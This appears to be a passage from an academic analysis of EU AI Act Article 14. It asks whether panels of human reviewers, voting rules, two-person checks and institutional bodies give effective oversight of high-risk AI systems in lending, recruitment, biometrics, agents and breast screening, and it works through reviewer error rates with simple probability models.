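Both the guidance and the case law leave room for a group of named people who each have full authority. The bank could assign three reviewers to every file, require each to read it and record a conclusion, and let any one of them overturn the rejection. The bank could then show what each reviewer had considered.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody on the panel has any power, but it gives up majority voting, so one mistaken reviewer could reverse a sound rejection. The new rule also would not have helped the applicant whose file contained two mistakes, because no reviewer thought her rejection should be overturned. To help her, the reviewers would have had to read one another's notes before reaching a final view, which makes their judgments less independent.

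A reviewer with the authority to overturn a rejection can still leave the reading to colleagues. The temptation may even be greater if a single objection is enough to overturn it, since reviewers could rely on one careful colleague to catch the error. The bank would have to check that each reviewer was doing the work, for instance by planting errors in the files and recording which ones each reviewer caught.

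### The case for overseeing the system instead

The institutional objection goes back to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. The evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies asked of them. Green found that the policies therefore gave a false sense of security, making it easier for governments to justify using faulty or controversial algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid answering for the harm those algorithms caused.

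Green proposed making institutional oversight the main safeguard. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight would work. That justification would then go through democratic public review, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, but it could still be required to show that its panel works before relying on it.

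The worry about false security extends beyond government. The economist Johannes Walter told Andrews that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about an AI system once someone is checking it. Adding reviewers could make this worse, because three signatures on a rejection look more reassuring than one, even if none of the people who signed could have spotted the problem.

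Some problems are very hard to see in a single file. Suppose the bank's system marks applicants down for moving home often, which puts people on short tenancies at a disadvantage. Each rejection looks reasonable, and all three reviewers uphold it. Adding a fourth reviewer to each file would not help, because finding the problem requires comparing many applicants to check whether moving often really predicts default, and fixing it requires the power to change the model or stop using it.

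### What courts show about the limits of individual oversight

Judges are a useful test of this argument because they seem to be ideal overseers. They are trained in law, experienced in weighing evidence, and already responsible for deciding cases. A court that uses a high-risk system to support decisions might simply treat the judge in each case as the system's overseer.

*Judges-in-the-loop?* considers this arrangement, in which judges look at each output and decide whether to follow, disregard or override it. After examining these judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, it concludes that overseeing such systems is too much for them alone. It proposes a different role for judges, which it argues would meet the Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

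*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) asks whether judges have the capacities the Act expects of overseers. It argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, because they may lack full control over the systems they use. It therefore calls for dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design with human review. Like Green, it takes seriously the criticism that human oversight can legitimise indiscriminate use of AI in the public sector.

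Judges' legal expertise does not necessarily prepare them to handle AI advice. Walter pointed out that judges have a lot of training in their own field, but that there was little research on how to improve their judgment when an AI system advises them. A panel of three judges may know more law than one judge, but it may still have no say over which system the court buys, how the developer updates it, or whether it treats similar defendants alike in other courtrooms.

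If this is true of judges, it is probably also true of loan officers, who have less independence from the organisation that employs them. However, the argument counts equally against a single reviewer. It is a reason for the bank not to rely on its panel for everything, but it doesn't justify replacing the panel with one person.

### Why institutions still need people on particular cases

An institution that oversees the whole system still needs people to review individual cases. A specialist team might establish that the bank's model treats groups of applicants fairly and seldom makes mistakes, but the model could still reject an applicant because of a debt owed by someone with the same name. Only someone who examines the applicant's file is likely to notice the error.

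The passenger-data ruling combines both levels. The CJEU required regular review of the criteria for selecting passengers and monitoring by data protection officers and national authorities. It still required people to review every match, partly to exclude discriminatory results that the general safeguards had failed to prevent.

The AI Act leaves little room for purely institutional oversight. Article 14 calls for overseers to be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons. *Better together* criticises the Act for lacking provisions on organisational oversight. Green's proposal is therefore better read as a criticism of laws like the Act than as an interpretation of it. A bank that set up an excellent oversight department but gave nobody the power to change a particular rejection would probably not comply.

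The proposals for courts don't ask for this either. One includes human review in the work of the new bodies, and the other keeps a role for judges. An oversight body would also normally have several members, who would need a rule for deciding whether to suspend a system when they disagreed. Moving oversight to the institution would then raise the question of group review again, in decisions that affect every applicant at once.

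### The four points of disagreement

Supporters of group review and both kinds of critic disagree about powers, accuracy, independence and accountability. On powers, they disagree about whether every overseer must personally be able to override or stop the system, or only the group. On accuracy, supporters expect a group to catch more of the AI's errors than one person would, while Green's critique gives reason to doubt that either catches enough.

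Independence matters because three votes are little better than one if the reviewers share the same blind spots, follow the same score or rely on one another to do the reading. Accountability concerns whether each voter, the panel or the bank must answer for a wrongful rejection that two people supported and one opposed.

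## Whether a group can use the powers Article 14 gives overseers

Suppose a Dutch engineering company uses an AI system to score job applicants and recommend whom to reject. The system is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. Three recruiters review each recommendation separately. One applicant has a German degree with a final grade of 1.3. In Germany 1.0 is the best grade, but the system reads the number on the Dutch scale, where 10 is the best, and recommends rejecting her. Two of the recruiters see a poor academic record and agree. The third, Jana, studied in Germany, so she knows that 1.3 is an excellent grade and suspects that the system misreads every German diploma.

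Jana's options here depend on the company's rule. Under a majority rule, two reviewers must agree to override a recommendation, so the rejection stands. Under a unanimity rule, the company may act on a recommendation only if all three accept it, so Jana's objection blocks the rejection. Under a halt rule, a majority decides each file, but any reviewer can stop the system, which freezes all undecided files until someone looks into the problem.

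Article 14(4) requires the people assigned to oversee a system to be "enabled" to do five things. This could mean that each person can do all five, or that they can do all five between them. The better reading seems to vary among the five.

### Understanding, awareness and interpretation

A team can divide much of the work of understanding and monitoring a system, the ability in point (a). Gaube and colleagues describe oversight in which an operator checks single outputs, a specialist takes borderline cases and developers track the system's behaviour over time. They want the organisation to assign each task explicitly. It would be odd to read the Act as requiring a recruiter to know every country's grading scale, since none can.

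Each reviewer still needs some understanding of the system. Jana's colleagues have no reason to ask her unless they know that it converts foreign grades and sometimes gets them wrong. Reviewers' observations also have to be collected in one place. If the company runs six panels and each sees one German graduate a month with a strangely low score, perhaps none of them will suspect a pattern, though it would be obvious to anyone who saw the six files together.

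Awareness of automation bias, in point (b), is much harder to divide among reviewers, because the bias can affect every vote. If Jana is the only one who questions the score, a majority rule lets two people who trust it outvote her. Under a unanimity rule, one alert reviewer can block a bad recommendation, but the company then depends on that person being at work.

Even awareness may not be enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on liability and human oversight, describes over-reliance as a failure that point (b) anticipates but cannot prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes more practical measures. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, give a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and train on cases known to be wrong. A company would have to apply these measures to every voter. If Jana's colleagues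 had needed to write down why they agreed, one of them might have looked at the diploma again.

Interpreting the output, under point (c), requires every voter to know what a score means, such as whether 38 ranks the applicant against others or estimates how well she would do the job. Jana can be the only one who understands German grades, provided that her colleagues hear from her before they vote, which doesn't happen when the three vote separately. The company could let any reviewer attach a note and ask for a second vote, although this would make the final votes less independent.

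Better information on the screen would reduce the need for a specialist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers see the system's confidence, its limits and the main factors behind its output when they decide. If the screen had shown "final grade: 1.3 out of 10" beside the name of a German university, all three reviewers could have spotted the mistake.

### Overriding an output when reviewers disagree

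Point (d), the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, is the hardest for majority voting to provide. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just someone who is present. If that applies to each overseer, majority rule fails because no member can override an output alone.

The other reading is that the panel holds the power. A judge on a three-member court has real authority even though two colleagues can outvote her, and the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for a similar arrangement. On this view, the panel could have overridden the system but wasn't persuaded that it should. A court could adopt either reading, though the personal one fits the wording slightly better because paragraph 4 describes what natural persons can do and never mentions a panel or other body.

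Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, give a formal test of how much power each rule gives to one person. They count an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. In their example, three factories stand among three lakes. Each must dump its waste in one of the two lakes it adjoins, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish. If the factories choose at the same time, none can guarantee that all the fish survive, so none is responsible when some die. If they choose in turn, the last factory can save the fish only in some cases. A process has "k-oversight" when each harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

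The test in their paper also applies to voting, though the paper is not about EU law. When three reviewers vote at the same time under a majority rule, none of them can guarantee that a wrongful rejection will fail. If they vote in turn, the order matters. Suppose Jana votes last, after both colleagues have accepted the rejection. No single reviewer could have prevented it, because neither colleague could do so alone and the result was settled before Jana's turn. If Jana instead votes first, against the rejection, and her colleagues then accept it, the last of them had the deciding vote and could have prevented it. Jana could not have prevented it in either order. Under a unanimity rule, all three can prevent it from the start, which is three-oversight.

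That result depends on which harms count. Mohsen and Naumov count dead fish in any lake as a harm, so a factory gets no credit for saving one lake by endangering another. Blocking a sound recommendation is also a mistake, and under a unanimity rule no reviewer can stop a colleague from making it. In a first round of hiring, wrongly rejecting an applicant is more serious than wrongly keeping one, who still faces an interview. A company could reasonably give each reviewer more power to prevent rejections than to cause them. Such an imbalance would be harder to defend for a medical alarm, where ignoring a correct warning might kill someone.

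The company may be able to give Jana personal power without letting her decide the whole case. It could let any reviewer strike out a recommendation, after which the panel would decide the application by majority on the other evidence. Point (d) joins its options with "or", so a reviewer who can disregard an output arguably has the power it describes, even if she cannot replace that output with her own decision. Jana's colleagues could still reject the applicant for lack of experience, for example, but they could not rely on the misread grade. However, they would already have seen the score, and people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own view, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). It would be better for reviewers who had not seen the score to make the second decision.

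Compliance also depends on whether the provider or the deployer set the majority rule. If the software gives every reviewer a working override and company policy tells them to wait for a second vote, the provider may well have complied with Article 14, but the company may not have given its overseers enough authority under Article 26(2). If the software only counts votes, its design may not comply with Article 14. The company might avoid the problem by assigning oversight to one person, such as the head of recruitment, and treating the three reviewers as advisers. That person would need all five abilities and enough time to use them.

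### Stopping the system in time

Jana has found a fault that affects more than one applicant, so blocking a single rejection does not fix it. Point (e) covers the power to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

Whether a vote is fast enough depends on how quickly harm builds up and whether the company can undo it. If the system scores 60 applications an hour and one in 20 applicants has a German degree, it misreads three diplomas an hour, and it will misread 48 more if the panel cannot meet for 16 hours. If the company holds every rejection for review, it can rescore those files the next day and the delay does little harm. If the system has already sent the rejections and filled the interview slots, it may be too late to correct the scores. A surgical robot or a lift can cause harm within seconds, which is too fast for any vote.

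It therefore makes sense to let one person stop the system but have a group decide whether to restart it. A needless stop usually causes a delay, and the group can restart the system soon afterwards. Restarting a faulty system exposes people to the original danger again, and the group normally has time to discuss the decision first.

Gaube and colleagues give a medical example in which these powers are spread over several levels. A radiologist who sees a mistake by a diagnostic system changes the report for that patient. The clinical lead can suspend the system for the type of finding affected, and a governance committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients. A company could similarly let recruiters correct single files and let the head of recruitment suspend the system. Jana would then need a way to reach the head of recruitment immediately. If she had to wait for a weekly meeting,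 nobody who knew about a fault could stop the system in time.

If every reviewer has a stop button, one mistaken or nervous person could hold up all hiring. The company can limit the damage by offering a narrower pause. Jana could suspend the scoring of foreign diplomas, for instance, while the system carried on with the rest. The company also has to decide what a "safe state" is for a recruitment system. Keeping applications open would qualify, but letting the deadline pass and rejecting everyone without a score would not.

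A reviewer may also be able to stop the system but be afraid to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that overseers need to know they may override the system, and that overriding it should not harm their careers where the employer measures how much work they complete. If the company ranks its recruiters by files closed per day, every pause counts against Jana in the ranking.

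### How the three rules compare

| | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | Halt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and interpretation (a, c) | A specialist helps only if colleagues hear the explanation before they vote | A specialist can block an output without persuading anyone | A specialist can act alone on a general fault, but needs a second vote on a one-off error |
| Awareness of automation bias (b) | At least two reviewers must stay alert | One alert reviewer can block a bad output | One alert reviewer can stop the system |
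| Overriding one output (d) | Takes two reviewers | One reviewer can block it, but cannot substitute another result | Takes two reviewers, unless one halts the whole system |
| Stopping the system (e) | Takes two reviewers, unless there is a separate stop button | Not covered, so reviewers must block each output in turn | Takes one reviewer |
| The applicant with the German degree | Rejected | Not rejected on this recommendation | On hold while the company investigates |

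The majority rule does worst on the powers to override the system's output and stop the system. The unanimity rule protects this applicant but does not help a German graduate whose file goes to another panel. The halt rule works well for a general fault but is poorly suited to cases where the system has misjudged only one person's career break.

Combining individual and group powers would come closest to meeting Article 14(4) on either reading. Any reviewer could block a recommendation or pause the system, and the group would vote on what to do with the application and when to restart. The company would have to specify which outputs a single reviewer can block. If these included recommendations to interview applicants as well as recommendations to reject them, one prejudiced reviewer could keep out every foreign applicant the system favoured. Estimating how many sound recommendations such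 a rule would block requires evidence on error rates.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that, until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, contracts settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. A company buying a recruitment system now could ask the provider for separate permissions to strike out an output, pause the system and restart it.

### What the two-person rule requires

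The two-person rule in Article 14(5), which supporters of group review will likely cite, covers only remote biometric identification. The European Commission's examples include a system that compares images from cameras in a stadium's walls with a database after an incident to find the offenders. In its view, a camera at the entrance that checks visitors against a list of banned people doesn't count, because visitors actively step in front of it. Neither does unlocking a phone with one's face.

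Suppose a football club uses the first kind of system on footage of a fight, and the system matches a face to a season-ticket holder. Three trained security officers check the match. Two confirm it, and the third says the man in the footage has differently shaped ears. May the club ban the season-ticket holder?

Read literally, the text allows the club to act on a two-to-one vote. At least two suitably qualified people must first have "separately verified and confirmed" the identification, and the paragraph does not say that nobody may object. But the two officers who confirmed the match must each have checked it personally. If one saw a colleague's approval and simply added another, the club has only one separate verification. An untrained officer's confirmation does not count.

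The literal reading would also let a deployer get around a refusal by asking more people. A club with two officers would have to drop the match if one refused to confirm it, but could go ahead despite that refusal if it added a third officer who confirmed. A club with ten officers could keep asking until it found two who agreed, even if the other eight had refused. Recital 73, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the rule by the significant consequences that an incorrect match can have for a person. Letting a deployer keep asking until it had enough confirmations would defeat the rule's purpose.

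A court could avoid this result by holding that a match is not "confirmed" while a qualified person who has checked it maintains that it is wrong. It could also accept that two confirmations satisfy paragraph 5 but find that ignoring a trained officer's specific reason for doubting a match breached the general requirement of effective oversight. The European Commission's consolidated text says that the two-person check applies "in addition", so the general requirement remains. The club would be safest if it chose the officers before the check began and treated any refusal to confirm as blocking action until someone had resolved it.

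The rule also excludes the hybrid confirmation tree, however accurate the tree is, because it can never produce two human confirmations of a match the system reported. In this procedure, a second officer decides only if the first disagrees with the system. If the first officer agrees with the match, the procedure ends with one human confirmation. If the first officer disagrees and the second sides with the system, the match still has only one human confirmation.

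The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. It removes the need for a second verifier but leaves the rest of Article 14 in place, so a border agency would still need at least one overseer with the abilities in paragraph 4. To justify the exception, the recital refers only to the "specificities" of these areas. The exception is uncomfortable because a wrong match may matter more to an asylum seeker than to a football supporter.

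### What the rule implies for other systems

One could infer that the Act accepts multiple reviewers generally. Legislators evidently thought a second person's check could reduce the risk of error, and paragraph 3 allows oversight measures to vary with the risk. On that reading, a recruiter or bank could adopt a similar check voluntarily.

The two-person rule can also be read to mean that the Act requires several reviewers only where it says so. Legislators required two people for only one kind of system, so a single overseer can be enough for the others. The exception supports this reading because it covers cases where requiring a second verifier would be disproportionate, even for biometric identification.

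These inferences are compatible because one concerns what the Act permits and the other what it requires. A recruitment company may use three reviewers but does not have to. Neither inference settles whether two of them may overrule Jana. Paragraph 5 gives little support to majority voting in particular, because it sets a minimum number of confirmations and does not mention a majority.

Copying the two-person check would also not be enough for compliance. The check happens only just before the deployer acts on an output, so it doesn't help anyone monitor the system over time or stop it. It also adds to the abilities in paragraph 4 and does not replace them. Applied literally to recruitment, it would have allowed the mistake Jana found, because two qualified people separately checked and confirmed the recommendation.

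### AI agents that act in many quick steps

Voting on outputs becomes much harder when the system is an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement in between. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith et al., 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. The Act has no separate category for agents, but they meet its definition of an AI system, and these recruitment agents are high-risk. A company cannot avoid this classification by splitting the work between several agents, because the Commission's draft guidelines, as reported in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), treat linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

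Suppose an agent handles 300 applicants and takes four steps for each. If three reviewers each spend 30 seconds on every step, they need 30 hours in total, and the agent has to wait for each vote. If they review only the final list, the misread grades will already have determined who got an interview.

More reviewers would not necessarily watch the steps more closely. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce actions and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. People who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. They also take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and three tired reviewers could easily approve the same plan for that reason.

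A group may be more useful here if its members take turns. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. For example, one recruiter could watch the agent for an hour, with full power to stop it, then hand over to a colleague. Someone could then always act at once, without waiting for a group vote.

Another answer is to make the important decisions before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that the person in charge write down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and norms it should take into account, and when it must hand control back to a person. The person then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions for the next round. Recital 73 gives some support to such limits, since it says oversight measures should, where appropriate, ensure that a system has built-in constraints it cannot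 override.

The proposal is partly a response to harm that no single action reveals. In its main example, an agent manages a researcher's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal looks reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students who want supervision, a pattern she would never have approved. Jana's case is similar, because a low score looks plausible for one German graduate but not for nearly all of them. The company could instruct the agent to stop and call in a person whenever applicants from one country score far below the rest, or whenever a converted grade decides a rejection.

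Majority voting is easier to defend for setting these limits than for stopping a system, because the reviewers have time to discuss the limits, and Jana could explain German grades before the agent had rejected anyone. Voting on limits goes beyond the proposal, which covers one person supervising one or more agents and leaves shared oversight for later work. The group would also still need someone who can intervene while the agent is running. The proposal maps the hand-over points onto the powers to override and stop in Article 14(4), and a hand-over achieves little if the person who receives it has to wait for two colleagues.

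Limits set in advance depend on what people foresee. If nobody at the company had thought about grading scales, it would have had no rule about converted grades, although a general check for unusual differences between countries might still have caught the problem. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also warns that documented limits and regular inspections can become a ritual that creates an illusion of control. The paper doubts that current agents follow such instructions reliably enough. It concludes that organisations should wait to deploy a high-risk agent if effective oversight requires this approach and the agent cannot support it.

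Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. When they wrote in April 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the European technical standard covering human oversight was still a confidential working draft.

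## Whether groups catch more of the AI's errors

The power to override an AI system is of little use to reviewers who don't notice when it is wrong. Three reviewers are more likely than one to include someone who notices, but the rule for combining their decisions determines whether that person's objection changes the result.

In the bank example, the system rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and three loan officers review each rejection separately. The bank could overturn a rejection if any officer objects, if a majority objects, or only if all three object. The first option is the same as the unanimity rule in Jana's company, where a rejection stood only if all three recruiters accepted it.

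### The error rates of three rules

Suppose each reviewer notices a wrongful rejection with probability p, and one reviewer's mistakes don't make another's more likely. All three notice it with probability p³. Exactly two notice it with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the person who misses it. Nobody notices it with probability (1 − p)³. The panel's catch rate is therefore:

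- p³ + 3p²(1 − p) if a majority must object;
- 1 − (1 − p)³ if any objection is enough;
- p³ if all three must object.

The same formulas give the panel's false-alarm rate if p stands for the chance that one reviewer wrongly objects to a sound rejection.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides realistic values for p. The researchers built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off. They had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted. Participants objected to the 26 usable planted errors 44% of the time, and to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

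With those rates, a majority of three independent reviewers would catch 41% of errors and raise false alarms on 2.8% of correct outputs. If any objection were enough, the panel would catch 82%, with 27% false alarms. If all three had to object, it would catch 9%, with 0.1% false alarms. Applied to the bank's 1,000 rejections, the rates give these results:

| | No review | One reviewer | Majority of three | Any objection | All three object |
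|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections overturned (of 100) | 0 | 44 | 41 | 82 | 9 |
| Sound rejections overturned (of 900) | 0 | 90 | 25 | 244 | 1 |
| Wrong final decisions (of 1,000) | 100 | 146 | 84 | 262 | 92 |

The majority rule produces the fewest wrong decisions because it blocks mistaken objections. But it also overturns three fewer wrongful rejections than a single reviewer would, so three more people would wrongly go without a loan. A bank that looked only at the bottom row would miss this and conclude that its panel had improved oversight.

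Letting a single objection overturn a rejection corrects 41 more wrongful rejections than the majority rule does, but it also overturns 219 more sound ones. That is worthwhile if a wrongful rejection does more than about five times as much harm as a loan the bank should have refused. The bank's own losses matter little under Article 14(2), which concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, but a loan that a borrower can't repay harms the borrower too.

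The bank's reviewers might catch fewer than 44% of errors, because the experts in the video study had some advantages over loan officers. The experts had formed their own view before seeing the AI's score, and the researchers had left out errors that nobody could have verified from the video. The experts also risked nothing by objecting, whereas a loan officer who objects may have to answer for the loan.

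The formulas also assume that reviewers miss different errors, which is not always true. All 12 experts accepted one video's wrong account of when DNA replicates, so no rule for combining their judgments could have caught that mistake.

### Why a majority can do worse than one person

In the example, the majority catches fewer wrongful rejections than one reviewer because each reviewer misses more than half of them. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, worked out when majorities help. Each person must be right more often than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026).

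For three voters, the gain from a majority vote is the majority formula minus p, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). A majority vote therefore helps if p is above one half and hurts if it is below. At 44%, the panel's catch rate is three percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. Adding more people lowers it further, to 39% for a majority of five.

For oversight, Condorcet's first condition has to hold on the system's mistakes, and panel members' good overall records don't show that it does. In the example, a single reviewer decides 854 of the 1,000 files correctly, far better than chance. But 810 of those are sound rejections that the reviewer left alone. On the 100 files where the system was wrong, the reviewer was right only 44 times, which is worse than chance.

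Whether a group catches more errors can also depend on the size of the error. Dong and colleagues found that experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. If a panel of three decided by majority, these rates would become 20%, 37% and 57%, so it would catch slightly more of the four-point errors but fewer of the smaller ones. If one objection were enough, the panel would catch 64%, 79% and 91%, though again with many more false alarms.

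A bank whose reviewers each miss most errors should therefore help them catch more individually before it relies on majority votes. One reviewer who caught 60% of wrongful rejections, perhaps because the screen showed the data behind the score, would catch more than a majority vote of three reviewers who each caught 44%.

### Two people who must both confirm a match

The two-person rule for remote biometric identification works like a panel of two in which either member can reject a match. Suppose two security officers at the football club check each biometric match, and each officer rejects 44% of wrong matches and 10% of correct ones.

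One officer working alone would then accept 56% of wrong matches. Two officers would both accept 31% of them (0.56 × 0.56), but they would both confirm only 81% of correct matches, compared with 90% for one officer.

Laux argues that if the rule were meant to make oversight more competent, it should require a third person. Following the political theorist Jon Elster, Laux holds that a group of two is almost always too small to gain accuracy by combining its members' judgments. This holds if half of the system's matches are wrong and each officer independently has probability p of judging a match correctly, whether the match is right or wrong. The pair then rejects a wrong match with probability 2p − p² and confirms a correct one with probability p². These average to p, so the second officer adds nothing to overall accuracy. A third officer and a majority vote would improve accuracy if p were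 above one half.

The result changes if wrong matches are common or officers are better at one kind of judgment than the other. With the 44% and 10% rates, two officers are more accurate than one if more than about 27% of the system's matches are wrong, and more accurate than a majority of three if more than about 37% are wrong. In the passenger-data case, at least five of every six people the system identified were false matches. At that proportion, one officer would judge 52% of matches correctly and two would judge 71% correctly. Adding a third voter, as Laux suggests, and deciding by majority would lower this to 50%.

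Laux's claim is therefore too broad, although it holds when both kinds of mistake are equally common and equally serious. The two-person rule is mainly meant to prevent incorrect matches, and the second officer stops almost half of those that one officer would have let through. The rule may guard against dishonest officers, as Laux suggests, but it can also make up for a lack of competence.

These rates come from people scoring teaching videos, and trained officers comparing faces may do much better or worse. Two officers looking at the same blurred image may also make the same mistake, so the second may prevent fewer wrong matches than the calculation suggests. A club would need to test its own officers on images of people whose identities it already knew.

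### When the AI has a vote

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person decides only if the first disagrees with the AI, which gives the AI one of three votes. Berger and colleagues calculate the tree's accuracy from the accuracy of each person, h, and of the AI, m. The result is right if the first person and the AI are both right (hm), if the AI is wrong but both people are right (h²(1 − m)), or if the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right ((1 − h)mh). The tree is as accurate as a majority vote of three people if the AI is as accurate as each person, and more accurate than that vote if the AI is more accurate than each person.

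The middle term matters most for oversight. When the AI is wrong, the tree gives the right answer only if both people are right, because the AI's wrong answer already counts as one vote. If each person judges such cases correctly 60% of the time, the tree corrects 36% of the AI's mistakes. One person deciding alone would correct 60% of them, and a majority vote of three people would correct 65%.

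In the same paper, Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and AI judgments. Two sets concerned skin cancer, two concerned geopolitical forecasting, one concerned deepfake videos, and one concerned whether defendants would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers ran the procedure with many combinations of the people who had judged it. The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people in all six sets. The gain ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for one type of skin image, and the tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majorities of 15 people.

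A developer can also influence how much power the people in the tree have. The AI usually produces a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it counts as cancer. If the threshold is so low that the AI calls every mole cancerous, the tree's result is "harmless" only when both doctors agree that the mole is harmless, while a threshold so high that the AI never reports cancer means both doctors must diagnose it for the tree's result to be "cancer". A hospital buying the system needs to know the threshold because it determines when one doctor's judgment is enough.

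In the other paper, *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues found that the tree was more accurate overall than people advised by the AI. It was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than they were when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The results cover 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people.

The difference arose when a person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people who received its advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. In the tree, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Advised people only had to keep the correct answer they already had, whereas the second person in the tree had to work out a case the AI had just gotten wrong.

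The 80% figure overstates how discerning advised people were. They also rejected the AI's advice 66% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, so they mostly stuck to their own answers either way. The second person in the tree went against the AI in 47% of disagreements when it was wrong and 29% when it was right. Neither arrangement was good at separating the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. The tree mainly increased agreement with the AI, which helped overall because the AI was usually right.

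When the AI was wrong, people who never saw its answer were right about five percentage points more often than people who did. Hiding the output until reviewers have judged the case might therefore help them catch more errors, without counting the AI's answer as a vote.

The tree's accuracy also depends on who breaks the tie. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the tree did better than AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the second person was among the best third of performers, but 1 to 3.3 points worse when that person was among the worst third. The tree also did worse in three comparisons in which the AI's advice came with explanations, all from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. Without help, people doing that task were right 51% of the time, barely enough to meet Condorcet's first condition.

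### Why higher accuracy can mean weaker oversight

Oversight is needed largely to catch the AI's mistakes, and a review procedure can have a good overall score while missing many of them. For example, people who approve everything an AI produces are exactly as accurate as the AI but catch none of its errors.

In all six datasets of the first paper, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree. If accuracy were the test of effective oversight, the best oversight in those six tasks would have been to remove the people. Article 14 does not allow that, so a provider needs more than higher accuracy to show that a procedure provides effective oversight.

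A defender of the tree can reply that it should be judged by how many people come to harm. A patient whose doctor dismisses the AI's correct warning of melanoma is no better off than one whose melanoma the AI missed. In the second paper's data, the tree gained roughly three correct results in cases where the AI was right for each one it lost in cases where the AI was wrong. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the tree reduces total harm, which is the aim of Article 14(2).

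This reply is good for medical diagnosis, where a mistake in either direction can injure the patient, but weaker for recruitment. If the recruiters didn't know the German grading scale, the tree would confirm most rejections of German graduates, and its good results for other applicants would offset these errors in the statistics. The German graduates would still be harmed, and this might amount to discrimination. The AI's remaining mistakes are also a large part of the leftover risks that Article 14(2) singles out, so an organisation that uses the tree should report separately how many of these mistakes its reviewers corrected.

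### What breast screening shows

Breast screening has pooled the judgments of several reviewers for decades. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes the usual European procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). If they disagree, or if both see something suspicious, the case usually goes to a consensus discussion or to arbitration. So one radiologist's suspicion is enough to trigger a second look, but not to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading but doubles the radiologists' workload, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

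AI can fit into this procedure as another reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design in which a high risk score from the software, like a radiologist's suspicion, sends a case to a meeting of two readers and a programme director. The software can't decide the case itself.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured how well people correct an AI in this role. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two British screening centres and replaced the second radiologist's verdict with a Google system's. Pairs of experienced readers then reviewed the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The researchers also knew from the women's later health records about cancers that appeared in the three years or so after the mammogram.

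In these cases, the AI had flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them, or 74%. That is far better than the 44% in the video study, although the tasks are very different. The arbitrators were also reviewing cases where someone had already raised a question, and they could expect most of the flags to be wrong.

The arbitrators also overruled 93 correct flags. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers, and the other 80 came to light later, through symptoms or at the next screening. The AI's marks partly explain these errors, because they were often in the wrong place. Of the 84 women for whom the researchers knew where the cancer was, 36 had no correct mark on the image. But another 24 had only correct marks, and the arbitrators still dismissed the flags.

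In the study, adding arbitration to the any-objection rule reduced wrongful recalls but also meant catching fewer cancers. If a flag from either the first reader or the AI had been enough for a recall, the procedure would have caught 65% of cancers and wrongly recalled about 12% of healthy women. With arbitration, it caught 49% and wrongly recalled about 3%. Two radiologists followed by arbitration had similar results, at 48% and 3.5%. These catch rates look low because the cancer totals include cancers that appeared later, which may have been invisible at the time.

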